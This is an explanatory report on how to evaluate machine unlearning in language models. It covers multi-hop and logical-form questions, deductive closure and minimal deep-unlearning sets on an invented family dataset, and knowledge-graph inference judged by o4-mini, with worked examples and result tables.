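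*GONE* argues that NEDS removes knowledge instead of hiding it, since the model never refuses to answer, but a model can also hide a fact by giving a wrong answer. The paper's own results on Llama suggest that knowledge remains, because NEDS lowered the average probability of the right answer only from 0.943 to 0.786 for direct questions and from 0.920 to 0.760 for reverse questions. These probabilities are hard to reconcile with a perfect score for forgetting, since a model that assigns an answer a probability of 0.786 would normally give that answer.

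### Whether GONE's longer questions need the target fact

NPO and NEDS removed almost all of Mistral's multi-hop recall, even though they trained the model only on direct questions. But Choi et al. and Shah et al. found that much of the multi-hop knowledge survived unlearning. One possible reason for the difference is that some of *GONE*'s multi-hop questions do not depend on the target fact.

DeepSeek writes each such question from the subject, a description of it, the final answer and a pattern of relations. One pattern goes from a film to its country of origin and then to that country's language. Neither relation is among the seven that the model has to forget, so no question with this pattern can involve a target fact.

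Most patterns include a relation from the list, but not necessarily the particular triple. Suppose the target fact is the director of a film. Seven of *GONE*'s 16 patterns start from a film. Three go through its director, two through its producer, and two start with its country of origin. A question built on any of the last four asks about the right film but does not depend on the forgotten fact. DeepSeek also does not receive the entities in the middle of the chain, so its instructions do not tie the question to them.

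The patterns alone do not show how many of the finished questions have this flaw. If many do, the multi-hop column does not measure what its name suggests. A precise unlearning method should not affect the model's answers to those questions, so a score near 1 would be a sign of collateral forgetting. Testing the retained facts would not detect this forgetting, because *GONE* deliberately takes them from relations that its chains do not use.

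A tester can prevent this by splitting each finished question back into single facts and checking that the target fact is among them. Qian and colleagues use a second language model for this and discard any question that skips a step or brings in an unrelated entity.

### Six logical forms

A reverse question changes the direction of a link, and a chain adds more links. Qian and colleagues go further by combining facts in six ways, taken mostly from textbook logic. The examples below follow theirs, except the alias question, which was added for this report.

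| Form | Reasoning | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A leads to B and B leads to C, so A leads to C | On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? | Europe |
| Rule application | Every A is B, and *x* is A, so *x* is B | What is Harry Potter responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker? | Catching the Snitch |
| Alias | *x* is the same as *y*, so what is true of *x* is true of *y* | Which school did Tom Riddle (Lord Voldemort) attend? | Hogwarts |
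| Intersection | *x* and *y* both have property A | What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? | Both are owls |
| Elimination | A or B is true, and A is not, so B is | If the Minister for Magic is not Scrimgeour, who is it? | Fudge |
| Backward inference | If A then B, and B is false, so A is false | Every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic, and X does not. What follows? | X is not his student |

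The researchers built 500 questions of each form from MQuAKE's facts and a smaller set from the Harry Potter novels. GPT-4o wrote the questions under instructions not to mention the forgotten fact, and another model checked that each had only one answer. Three graduates then inspected 50 questions of each form and found that nearly all split correctly into the intended facts.

That check does not show that a model needs those facts to answer. The example of backward inference contains both of its premises, so someone who has never heard of Dumbledore can solve it. The rule question states that Harry is a Seeker, so answering it requires only knowing what Seekers do. An elimination question has the same weakness if it lists the candidates and rules out all but one. A control would replace the names with invented ones and ask again. If the model still reaches the matching answer, the question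 measures reasoning rather than memory.

### The hardest form depends on the method

Qian and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Three of the methods are gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors. The others work differently:

- Representation misdirection (RMU) disturbs the model's internal representation of the target text.
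- Prefix-aware localised unlearning (PALU) evens out the probabilities of the likeliest words at the start of a sensitive answer.
- Attention shifting turns the model's attention away from important words in the target text.

For each pairing of method and model, the table shows which of the six forms kept the most knowledge and that form's forget quality in per cent. A lower percentage means that more knowledge survived.

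| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Elimination, 33.3 | Elimination, 7.4 | Elimination, 17.6 |
| NPO | Backward, 26.8 | Elimination, 4.7 | Elimination, 15.9 |
| Task vectors | Backward, 27.6 | Elimination, 25.8 | Elimination, 31.6 |
| RMU | Rule, 6.8 | Intersection, 10.8 | Elimination, 29.5 |
| PALU | Rule, −26.0 | Backward, −0.9 | Backward, 11.6 |
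| Attention shifting | Rule, −54.8 | Rule, 30.9 | Chain, 10.5 |

Elimination was the most resistant form in eight of the 18 pairings, seven of them with gradient ascent, NPO or task vectors. Rule application and backward inference were each the most resistant in four. The chain, which most earlier multi-hop tests relied on, was the most resistant in only one, so a developer who tested only chains would have missed the most resistant form in the other 17.

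In eight of the 18 pairings, the model forgot chains better than direct questions. This depended largely on the method, since all three models did so with task vectors and none did with PALU or attention shifting. The task vector results are hard to reconcile with Shah and colleagues' finding that leftover knowledge increases with depth, because task vectors were among the methods that showed that increase most clearly. However, only Shah and colleagues filtered out questions that the model could not answer before unlearning.

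The meaning of a high score also varies with the form of the question. After attention shifting, Llama lost 71.0% of its accuracy on elimination questions, 61.5% on aliases and 72.5% on intersections. Forgetting the facts cannot explain those losses, because Llama lost only 5.8% of its accuracy on direct questions and so could still state nearly all the facts. RMU and PALU show the same pattern on Llama, with losses of about a fifth on direct questions and between 76% and 88% on those three forms.

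A general loss of reasoning ability does not fully explain the failures on these questions, because Llama kept 99.2% of its score on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, after RMU. The training may have disrupted how the model handles certain kinds of question. Asking the model questions of the same six forms about retained facts would help to settle this. If it fails those as often, the form is the problem and the target facts may be intact.

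Qian and colleagues also tried several ways to restore forgotten answers without supplying new information. They often succeeded, usually more easily with indirect questions than with direct ones.

### Scores below zero

Five scores in their results are negative because accuracy rose. Three are for Llama after attention shifting: −54.8% on rule application, −43.9% on backward inference and −16.3% on chains. The other two are for PALU: −26.0% on rule application for Llama and −0.9% on backward inference for Qwen3-14B.

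The largest one, a forget quality of −54.8%, means that Llama's accuracy on the rule questions rose to 1.548 times its original level. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, Llama must have answered at most 65% of them correctly at the start (1 / 1.548). It therefore got at least 35% wrong initially, and it began answering some of those correctly during unlearning.

The model probably became better at this type of question. Attention shifting also strengthens the model's attention to important words in the retained text, which may have helped. Such gains could hide forgetting. If Llama answered 200 of the 500 rule questions before unlearning and about 310 afterward, it might have kept all 200, or lost 100 of them and gained about 210 others.

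Negative scores also make averages misleading. Of Llama's six scores for attention shifting, three are above 60% and three are below zero. Their average of 15% makes the method look as if it removes a little knowledge everywhere.

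## Facts that can be deduced by fixed rules

Most of the indirect questions so far use the target fact as a premise, but it can also be a conclusion. In the family example from the opening section, a model that has forgotten who a child's mother is can still reveal who she is by naming the child's father and his wife.

A model may still hold facts from which the target, the fact it was meant to forget, can be deduced. Rewording the question about the target may never reveal this, because those facts are answers to other questions. In their work on deep unlearning, Wu and colleagues therefore check every fact the model still holds and use fixed logical rules to find out whether the target follows from them.

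### Rules and deductive closure

Four triples describe the family in their example:

- (Camila, child, Wyatt)
- (Camila, husband, Xavier)
- (Wyatt, father, Xavier)
- (Wyatt, mother, Camila)

Two rules connect these triples, with A, B and C standing for any people:

1. If (A, husband, B) and (C, father, B), then (C, mother, A).
2. If (C, mother, A), then (A, child, C).

Suppose the target fact is that Wyatt is Camila's child. If a model loses only this triple, it still retains the fact that Camila is Wyatt's mother, and the target follows from that by rule 2. If the model also loses the mother triple, that triple still follows from the husband and father triples by rule 1, and the target then follows by rule 2.

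The deductive closure of a set of facts is the set plus everything the rules can derive from it. To compute it, a tester applies every rule wherever it fits, adds the results to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. The closure of the husband and father triples alone contains all four triples.

Let *K* be the facts the model knew before unlearning, *U* the facts it has lost, *R* the rules and Ω the closure. The model has deeply unlearned a target *k* if

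*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*)

This means that the target fact *k* cannot be deduced from the remaining facts using the rules. Superficial unlearning requires only that *k* is one of the lost facts.

### How much the model has to forget

A model that forgot everything would meet this definition, so the test also needs a standard for how much forgetting is enough. Wu and colleagues use the minimal deep unlearning set. Losing all the facts in such a set makes the target impossible to deduce, and restoring any one of them makes it deducible again. The family example has two minimal sets:

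- the child, mother and husband triples
- the child, mother and father triples

Both sets contain the child triple, which is the target, and the mother triple, which implies it. They differ only in which premise of rule 1 the model forgets, so it can retain either the fact about Camila's husband or the fact about Wyatt's father, but not both.

A minimal set can be larger than the smallest possible set. Suppose ten pairs of facts each imply the target, and the same fact appears in all ten pairs. Forgetting the target and the shared fact is enough. Forgetting the target and the ten other facts also works, and those eleven facts are a minimal set because restoring any of the ten would complete a pair that implies the target. Both outcomes receive perfect scores, although the model loses two facts in the first and eleven in the second.

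### Recall and accuracy

Recall measures how much of a minimal set the model has lost. If there are several minimal sets, the best match counts:

recall = the largest value of |*U* ∩ *M*| / |*M*| over all minimal sets *M*

The vertical bars mean the number of facts in a set. Accuracy measures how much of everything else the model has kept, using the minimal set *M* that gave the best match:

accuracy = |(*K* \ *M*) \ *U*| / |*K* \ *M*|

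Facts in *M* do not count towards accuracy, since the model is supposed to lose them. The family example gives these scores:

| Triples the model loses | Recall | Accuracy | Does the target still follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1/3 | 1 | Yes |
| Child, mother | 2/3 | 1 | Yes |
| Child, mother, husband | 1 | 1 | No |
| Husband, father | 1/3 | 0 | Yes |
| All four | 1 | 0 | No |

Removing only the target gives a recall of 1/3, because it is one of the three facts in each minimal set. Accuracy is 1 because the model has lost nothing else. (With so few facts, only one lies outside the minimal set, so accuracy can only be 0 or 1.)

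Losing the mother triple as well doubles recall to 2/3 but provides no extra protection, since the target still follows from the husband and father triples. The target can be deduced whenever recall is below 1, because blocking every deduction requires losing a complete minimal set, which would bring recall to 1. Recall therefore measures progress toward deep unlearning, and a model with a recall of 0.9 has still failed. The current version of Wu and colleagues' paper adds Success-DU, a measure of success in deep unlearning, alongside recall.

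### Finding the minimal sets

To calculate recall exactly, a tester needs every minimal set, and there can be very many. If ten separate pairs of facts each imply the target, the model can break each pair by forgetting either fact, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sets. When the pairs share facts, even finding the smallest set is difficult. It is equivalent to the vertex cover problem in graph theory, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

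Wu and colleagues therefore collect a sample of minimal sets by making random choices:

1. Start a list of facts to forget, containing only the target.
2. Find every way to derive the target with a single rule. From each derivation, pick one premise at random and add it to the list, unless the list already contains one of the premises.
3. Do the same for each fact just added, because the rules might rebuild it. Continue until no rule can rebuild anything on the list from facts outside it.
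4. Discard any fact that the model never held directly. The closure can contain such facts.
5. Prune the list by restoring each fact that turns out to be unnecessary.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with new random choices and collect the different results.

In the family example, the list starts with the child triple. Rule 2 derives it from the mother triple, so the mother triple is added to the list. Rule 1 derives the mother triple from the husband and father triples, so the procedure adds one of those two. Neither rule can derive the added triple, so the list is complete. Another run may pick the other triple and find the other minimal set.

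Pruning matters when derivations overlap. Suppose a target follows from facts P and Q together, and also from Q and S. The procedure might pick P to break the first pair and then Q to break the second. But forgetting Q alone breaks both pairs, so the model can keep P.

Wu and colleagues prove that every set the procedure returns is minimal, but it may miss other minimal sets. Because recall uses the best match, a missing set can only lower the score. The recall figures in their experiment are therefore lower bounds, and a model that had blocked every deduction could still score below 1. The procedure does explore many alternatives, finding between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts they tried.

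### A family tree of invented people

The calculation requires a complete list of facts and rules, which nobody has for the real world. Wu and colleagues therefore created EDU-RELAT, a dataset about 100 invented people. It contains 48 rules, 400 facts about family relationships, and 300 biographical facts, which are each person's birth year, birthplace and job.

They tried to make the data realistic. Children usually take their father's surname and are often born in the same US state as a parent. Mothers are a plausible number of years older than their children, and jobs suit the period in which a person lived. (The list includes stenographers and television repairmen as well as software engineers.)

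The current version of the paper calls the dataset Eval-DU and also uses MQuAKE for real-world facts that can be deduced from others in one step. The dataset seems to have grown. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) count 862 facts about 100 people in Eval-DU. If each person still has three biographical facts, 562 of the 862 concern family relationships.

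Family facts are a hard test because they are so redundant. In one of the passages that Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri wrote from this data, Richard Perry has a wife, Parker Ross, and four children called Reid, Reed, Raymond and Quentin. Suppose the target is that Richard is Reid's father, that Parker is the mother of all four, and that the model knows each relationship in both directions. The usual rules about families can then recover the target in several ways:

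- Richard's list of children includes Reid.
- Reid has three siblings, and Richard is their father.
- Reid's mother is Parker, who is married to Richard.

One way to block all of these is to make the model forget both directions of Reid's link to his father, his mother and each of his three siblings, which makes ten facts. This set is minimal because any one of the ten, if kept, would lead back to Richard. Links to aunts, uncles and cousins could add more. Wu and colleagues likewise report that deep unlearning of a single fact in EDU-RELAT can require the model to forget more than ten.

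Deep unlearning is demanding. Someone who asks a model to forget who his father is may not want it to forget his mother and siblings too, but if it remembers them, anyone can deduce who his father is. The definition of deep unlearning exposes this conflict but doesn't specify which facts the model should forget.

### Four methods and one fact at a time

Wu and colleagues trained four models on the dataset until they had memorised all its facts, so a failure after unlearning could not be due to a model never having learned the fact. The models were OpenAI's GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), Microsoft's Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion), and Meta's larger Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

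The researchers chose five target facts for each of eleven family relationships, 55 in total, and unlearned each one separately, a much lighter task than unlearning the hundreds of targets in Choi and colleagues' tests. They used gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and Who's Harry Potter (WHP), which was originally used to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels.

WHP starts, as task vectors do, with a copy of the model that has had extra training on the target fact. Where task vectors subtract the change in weights, WHP adjusts the probability of each possible next word:

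new score = *P*(original) − α × max(*P*(copy) − *P*(original), 0)

The words that the copy favours more than the original become less likely, and a larger α strengthens the effect.

Each method has a setting that controls its strength, such as the number of training steps for gradient ascent. Stronger settings erase more of the supporting facts, which raises recall, but also erase more of the other facts, which lowers accuracy. The researchers therefore tried several settings for every target and reported the accuracy when recall was at least 0.8 and the recall when accuracy was at least 0.8. The table gives the average accuracy when recall was at least 0.8.

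| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vectors | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| WHP | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

No method averaged 0.8 on both recall and accuracy for any model. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 came closest, with an accuracy of 0.77. At that accuracy, forgetting one fact meant losing roughly 160 others, out of about 700, that the model could have kept. With accuracy held to at least 0.8, gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.75 on Llama 2 and 0.73 on Llama 3, compared with 0.70 and 0.44 for NPO and 0.58 and 0.48 for task vectors.

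Superficial unlearning was much easier. Gradient ascent could make the models forget the target fact itself without a significant loss of accuracy, so a tester who asked only the direct question would have concluded that the method worked well.

WHP did badly because it could not make the model forget enough of the supporting facts, even with α set to 100 million. Its formula lowers the scores of only those words that the further-trained copy scores higher than the original model does. If extra training on "Camila's child is Wyatt" does not make the copy more likely to name Camila as Wyatt's mother, the score for that answer stays the same however large α is.

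These results are averages, so some methods may have passed both thresholds on individual targets. The settings were also far apart. Wu and colleagues tried gradient ascent for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps (and 32 for GPT2-XL), and the best balance might have been at 5 or 6. However, the comparison favored the methods in one way, because it used the results for each target to choose the setting, whereas a developer would have to choose without knowing all the facts and rules.

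The 0.8 threshold is also more lenient for some targets than for others. With a minimal set of three or four facts, a model has to lose all of them to reach a recall of 0.8. With ten facts, it can keep two, even though either may be enough to deduce the target. The failure to reach 0.8 on both recall and accuracy is therefore a failure to meet a standard weaker than deep unlearning.

### Damage close to the target

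Unlearning mostly damaged other family facts. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two Llama models, accuracy was still above 0.8 on biographical facts but only 0.6 on family facts. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because family facts are closer to the target, which is also a family fact.

The model may lose facts close to the target because they are logically connected to it, or only because they resemble it. The answer to a question about family relationships is a person's name, while the answer to a biographical question is a year, a state or a job. Training a model not to name Wyatt in answer to one family question could therefore make it worse at naming people in general. A tester could separate these explanations by comparing the facts lost about the target person's relatives with those lost about people in an unrelated branch of the family tree.

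The distinction affects how to read the recall scores, because the developers gave each method only the target fact, not its supporting facts. Recall could rise only if the damage from unlearning spread to those supporting facts. Suppose a method erased the target and a random 40% of other family facts, about the share that gradient ascent erased on the Llama models. From a ten-fact minimal set, it would erase the target and, on average, 3.6 of the other nine, for a recall of 0.46. Taking the best match among several minimal sets would raise this further. So gradient ascent probably does erase supporting facts more often than other family facts, but a recall of 0.8 makes it look more selective than it is.

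The experiment also omitted the common safeguard of additional training on facts the model should keep. This training might have raised accuracy, but it could also have preserved facts from which the target can be deduced, unless the developer knew which ones to exclude.

### Whether larger models do better

Gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors generally did better on the Llama models than on the two smaller ones. For gradient ascent, accuracy at a recall of 0.8 averaged 0.64 on the smaller models and about 0.75 on the Llama models. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models capture the relations between facts better, so unlearning one fact is more likely to affect the facts that support it.

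The other measure, recall with accuracy held to at least 0.8, supports this less well. Task vectors reached 0.61 on GPT2-XL and 0.49 on Phi-1.5, slightly more than the 0.58 and 0.48 on the Llama models. NPO did better on the Llama models (0.70 and 0.44) than on GPT2-XL (0.18) and Phi-1.5 (0.38), but nearly all of that gain came from Llama 2. Llama 3 is newer and slightly larger than Llama 2, yet it did worse on most of the measures.

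Comparing four models from three developers cannot isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in training data and design. All four are small by current standards. A fairer test would compare several sizes of the same model family, trained on the same facts, and separately measure how well each size can deduce one family relationship from others.

### How the model first learned the facts

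How a developer teaches facts to a model can affect how easily the model forgets them. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri tested this with extended versions of Eval-DU and TOFU. They taught models the same facts in different wordings, then used gradient ascent and task vectors to unlearn some of the facts. To check what remained, they measured the probability the models gave to the correct ending of a description that was not in the training data.

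Facts to be forgotten were harder to unlearn when only they appeared in three wordings, and easier to unlearn when only the facts to be kept did. Giving all the facts three wordings improved the balance between forgetting and keeping. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri had considered that repetition might make a fact harder to erase, or that varied wording might instead help the model organise its knowledge and make each fact easier to target. The results suggest that both effects exist and that varied wording helps on balance when a developer uses it for all the facts.

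They also taught the models whole paragraphs, such as a short biography that gives Richard Perry's birth year, job, wife, children and parents. Removing one fact from a paragraph while keeping the others was much harder than removing all of them. Putting each fact in a separate sentence made it easier to remove just one.

These experiments tested whether a model forgot the facts it was asked to forget, not whether anyone could still deduce them. But they matter for deep unlearning, which often has to remove some facts about a family and keep others. Those facts tend to appear together in ordinary text, whereas Wu and colleagues' original experiment taught them as separate questions and answers. Deep unlearning could therefore be harder for a model that learned about the same family from biographies.

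### Missing rules and false rules

If the test is missing a rule, the closure will be too small, and a model may appear to have deeply unlearned a fact that people can still deduce. For example, without the rule that a sibling's father is usually one's own father, the test would leave out Reid's three siblings, and a model could pass while still naming Richard as the father of all three.

A false rule causes the opposite error. Some rules about families are true by definition. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Ron and Ginny Weasley are both children of Arthur and Molly, so they must be siblings. The rule in the Camila example, that a father's wife is his child's mother, can fail because the wife may be a stepmother. Applied to real families, this rule would sometimes identify the wrong woman as the mother. It would also sometimes require a model to forget a marriage that does not reveal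 who the mother is. A test that treats the rule as certain cannot account for this uncertainty.

Even in an invented world, fixed rules can miss clues that make a fact likely without proving it. Children in EDU-RELAT usually take their father's surname, so anyone looking for Reid Perry's father can start with the men called Perry. Birth years rule out some of them, and a shared birthplace makes others more likely. A model could therefore get a perfect recall score and still leave only one or two plausible candidates for his father. The next section covers such clues.

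The list of facts also has to be complete. The EDU-RELAT list is complete because Wu and colleagues wrote every fact and trained the models on all of them. A developer could run the same calculation on a public database, but if the database is missing a supporting fact, the fact meant to be forgotten could still be deducible.

### A perfect reasoner and an imperfect model

The closure shows what someone could deduce by applying all 48 rules correctly, for as many steps as necessary. Wu and colleagues do not ask the unlearned model to make these deductions. A low recall therefore means that the target follows from the model's remaining answers, but the model may be unable to produce it.

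GPT2-XL and Phi-1.5 might well fail to deduce that Camila is Wyatt's mother even when they can recall both facts in rule 1. The stronger models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* could not combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning.

How much this matters depends on who is trying to recover the fact. An ordinary user who asks a model one question learns only what the model can work out by itself. For a determined investigator who collects clues one by one and combines them, the closure is a better guide to what can be recovered than the model's own reasoning. The closure even assumes less knowledge than a capable investigator would have, because it ignores what they already know from other sources. If the identity of Wyatt's father is public knowledge, the investigator needs to get only the name of the father's wife from the model.

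The score can also err in the other direction, by counting a fact as forgotten when the model has only stopped answering one question about it. If the model no longer names Camila's husband when asked directly, recall goes up, but the model might still answer "Xavier" if the question were worded differently. Testing every supporting fact with paraphrases and reverse questions would make the score more reliable, but it would multiply the number of questions, since each target requires a check of the whole knowledge base.

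The rules also simplify by treating each fact as either known or forgotten. Wei and colleagues point out that a model may have only partial or uncertain knowledge of a fact, even after training on it. A model that gives "Xavier" a 40% chance of being Camila's husband and a 90% chance of being Wyatt's father has partly kept the deduction, but the rules can only mark each question as passed or failed.

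## Facts that can be inferred from what the model still believes

Fixed rules suit families because many family relations follow from others by definition. Elsewhere, one fact more often makes another likely without proving it. Wei and colleagues give several examples based on the relations in YAGO3-10:

- Someone who plays for a club probably lives in the city or country where the club is based.
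- Someone who studies at a university probably has legal residence nearby.
- Someone who works in a country probably speaks its official language.

Suppose a model has lost the fact that Paris is the capital of France. It may still retain the facts that the Élysée Palace is in Paris and that the palace is the seat of the French government. These suggest that Paris is the capital, because governments usually sit in the capital. The Dutch government is an exception, since it sits in The Hague and the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam. A tester using fixed rules must either leave out a pattern like this or treat it as certain.

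Wei and colleagues therefore keep the graph and drop the rules. They record how confident the unlearned model is in each fact, and a model judge rates how strongly the facts together support the target. The target counts as unlearned if

*f*(*G*, *e*) ≤ γ

where *e* is the target fact, *G* is the graph of facts the model still holds, *f* is the judge's rating and γ is the highest rating the tester will tolerate. Under fixed rules the target either follows or does not, whereas here it can follow to a greater or lesser degree.

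### From a yes-or-no question to a supporting path

Nobody can list everything a model believes, so the test uses the knowledge graph YAGO3-10 to decide what to ask. The test builds a graph for each target fact in six steps.

1. Start at the target's subject and take every entity within three links of it in YAGO3-10 as a candidate.
2. For each candidate, ask the unlearned model whether a given relation connects the two entities. The model chooses between Yes, No and Unknown.
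3. Adjust the model's probabilities for the three answers so that they match how often it is right.
4. Keep the triple if Yes is the most probable answer and the entropy of the three probabilities is at most 1.
5. Repeat from each entity reached, up to three steps from the subject.
6. Discard every triple that is not on a path to the target's object.

The candidates in step 1 need not be true. YAGO3-10 provides the entities and relation types, and the model's answers determine which triples enter the graph.

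Wei and colleagues chose the question's wording by testing several versions on 370 true triples and 370 plausible false ones. They also tried giving the model two entities and a list of possible relations, but it often picked relations that did not hold. Offering "Unknown" as an answer made the model more cautious and more accurate.

Step 3 matters because the probabilities a model assigns to its answers can be far from its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it assigns a probability of 80% are right. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was badly underconfident, with an average gap of 0.475 between its confidence and its accuracy. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, reduced this gap to 0.031. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it reduced the gap from 0.083 to 0.067.

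The entropy in step 4 is the measure of uncertainty that also appears in the known-fact filter, here with three options. For an answer with probabilities of 0.8 for Yes and 0.1 each for No and Unknown, it is

*H* = −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.258 + 0.332 + 0.332 = 0.92

so the triple just passes. Two more invented answers show how the threshold behaves.

| Yes | No | Unknown | Entropy | Result |
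|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.92 | Kept |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 | Dropped |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.99 | Kept |

The last two rows are in an odd order. The test drops a triple to which the model assigns a probability of 70% and keeps one to which it assigns 55%, because entropy depends on how the remaining probability is spread. A cut-off on the probability of Yes would avoid this.

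### How the judge turns a graph into a score

The judge is o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. It receives the surviving triples, their entropies and the target fact. It is instructed to treat the triples as true, use no other knowledge, and rate from 0 to 5 how well the target can be inferred. A 0 means no logical path exists, and a 5 means the graph contains a confident direct statement or several confident chains. A rating of 3 or more means the target can reasonably be inferred.

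In one example from the instructions, the question is whether Einstein lived in the United States. The graph contains three facts: he worked at Princeton University, the university is in New Jersey, and New Jersey is in the United States. The reasoning is sound, but the model is unsure of the first fact, so the rating is 3.

For each target, the effectiveness of unlearning is

effectiveness = (rating before − rating after) / rating before

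and the final score is the average over all targets. If the rating falls from 5 to 3, effectiveness is (5 − 3) / 5 = 0.4. By the judge's own scale, the target can still be inferred, so an effectiveness of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of the facts are safe.

For comparison, Wei and colleagues ran a direct test that gave the judge only the target triple and the model's confidence in it.

Besides indirect evidence, the graph can include the target triple itself, or another relation between the same two entities, if the unlearned model still answers Yes to it. After one unlearning run, the model was much less certain that Alexander Morten played for the football club Wanderers (entropy rose from 0.437 to 1.328), but it still answered that he worked there (0.512 to 0.644). The judge inferred from his working there that he played there. This is a leak, but it is closer to a reworded question than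 to an inference from other facts, and the effectiveness score counts both kinds of leak together.

### Results for 200 target facts

Wei and colleagues picked 200 facts that each of the two models already knew and applied five unlearning methods. Two were gradient ascent and NPO, and the other three were:

- Random labels, which trains the model on the target facts with random words in place of the right ones.
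- NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the targets with ordinary training on retained facts.
- SCRUB, which pushes the model's answers away from the original model's on the targets and keeps them close on retained facts.

They ran each method both by changing all the weights and by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also presented the target facts both as plain sentences and as the same kind of Yes/No/Unknown question that the test uses. With two models, this made 40 settings.

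In all 40 settings, effectiveness was lower with the full graph than in the direct test. It fell by at least 20% in 33 settings and by more than 30% in 27.

These percentages make the difference look larger than it often is, because many methods had barely worked. With random labels and LoRA on Llama, for example, effectiveness fell by 37%, but only from 0.027 to 0.017. The median gap across the 40 settings was about 0.08. The direct test does overstate forgetting, but usually only modestly where unlearning had clearly worked. In the 12 settings where the direct test gave a score above 0.5, the median fall was 15%.

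Two settings for Llama, both of which use questions for training, show how the result depends on damage to other facts. The last column gives the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Method | Effectiveness, direct test | Effectiveness, full graph | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with LoRA | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.936 |
| NegGrad+ on all weights | 0.956 | 0.904 | 0.175 |

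NegGrad+ scored far better than NPO on both measures of forgetting, but it changed the model's answers to more than 80% of the nearby facts, which left few paths for inferring the target fact. NPO preserved more of the nearby facts, and so more of the evidence for the target. It was also one of only two settings out of 40 that scored above 0.5 on the full graph and kept more than 80% of nearby answers unchanged.

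Heavy damage to a model does not always remove the evidence for the targets. SCRUB, applied to all of Llama's weights, scored 0.959 in the direct test, so the targets were almost gone. The model had also lost 76% of the triples in the original supporting graphs, yet effectiveness with the full graph was only 0.658. The remaining triples may have been enough to support many targets. But the model changed its answers to 85% of nearby facts, so some of its Yes answers may have been new errors that happened to form a path.

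### The Toronto architects

One of the target facts was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. The table gives the entropy of the model's answers before and after unlearning.

| Triple | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| (B+H Architects, created, Brookfield Place) | 0.252 | 1.127 |
| (B+H Architects, known for, Brookfield Office Properties) | 0.134 | 0.512 |
| (Brookfield Office Properties, owns, Brookfield Place) | 0.110 | 0.441 |

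The target's entropy rose above 1, so it failed the filter and counted as forgotten. The other two triples passed: the architects are known for their connection with a property company, and the company owns the building. The judge inferred the target from these two triples.

No fixed rule would allow this inference, since a company can own buildings that a given architect had nothing to do with. Such a clue would still help an investigator find the answer.

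The model's confidence in the target fact may also have only fallen, since an entropy of 1.127 is compatible with a probability of up to 72% for Yes if No and Unknown share the rest equally. In that case, the direct test would be wrong about this fact even without the other two triples.

### How the threshold and the training format change the verdict

Lowering the threshold below 1 makes unlearning look more effective. In the Toronto example, a threshold of 0.5 would exclude the fact that connects the architects to the property company, and the path would disappear. Wei and colleagues found the same tendency across their experiments. They conclude that facts the model holds with low confidence contribute to inference, and that a test that ignores them will overestimate forgetting.

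"Low confidence" covers a wide range here. An entropy of 0.512 with Yes as the favourite means that Yes has a probability of at least 0.88, which most people would call fairly sure. At an entropy of 1, the probability can be as low as 0.5. There is a strong case for keeping facts at the lower entropy. A fact to which the model assigns a probability of only 0.5 is weak evidence, and a chain of three such facts is weaker still, with a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%, if the three are independent. The judge's instructions deal with this by labelling every triple with an entropy above 0.75 "not confident" and giving chains of such triples a lower rating.

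The format used in unlearning had a larger effect. When Wei and colleagues applied gradient ascent to all of Llama's weights, effectiveness was 0.076 if they trained on sentences and 0.622 if they trained on questions. The share of nearby answers that stayed the same was 0.951 with sentences but only 0.262 with questions.

Training on questions uses the same format as the test, so it can teach the model to stop answering Yes. The graph then empties even if the model still knows the facts. Some models trained this way stopped giving any of the three permitted answers. Wei and colleagues added a fact to the graph only if Yes was the model's most probable next word, which keeps out garbled answers. However, this also counts a fact as forgotten when the model can no longer follow the format. Asking an open question about the same fact, or offering different answer options, would help to distinguish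 forgetting from a failure to follow the format.

### Whether the judge uses only the evidence

The judge, o4-mini, may already have learned the target fact. If it has learned who designed Brookfield Place, for example, it could rate a weak path as convincing because the conclusion is true. The test would then count the judge's knowledge as the unlearned model's.

Wei and colleagues read the judge's explanations for 50 targets to check whether it reasoned from the supplied triples alone, and it did in all 50. They also hid some triples at random to vary the strength of the evidence, then compared the judge's ratings with those of three PhD students who had the same instructions. The average ratings correlated strongly.

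Both the judge and the human raters made mistakes where their ratings differed. The judge sometimes missed a path with several steps, and people struggled with large graphs of 50 to 100 triples. In one case with 47 triples, the human rating was 0 even though the target fact was in the list.

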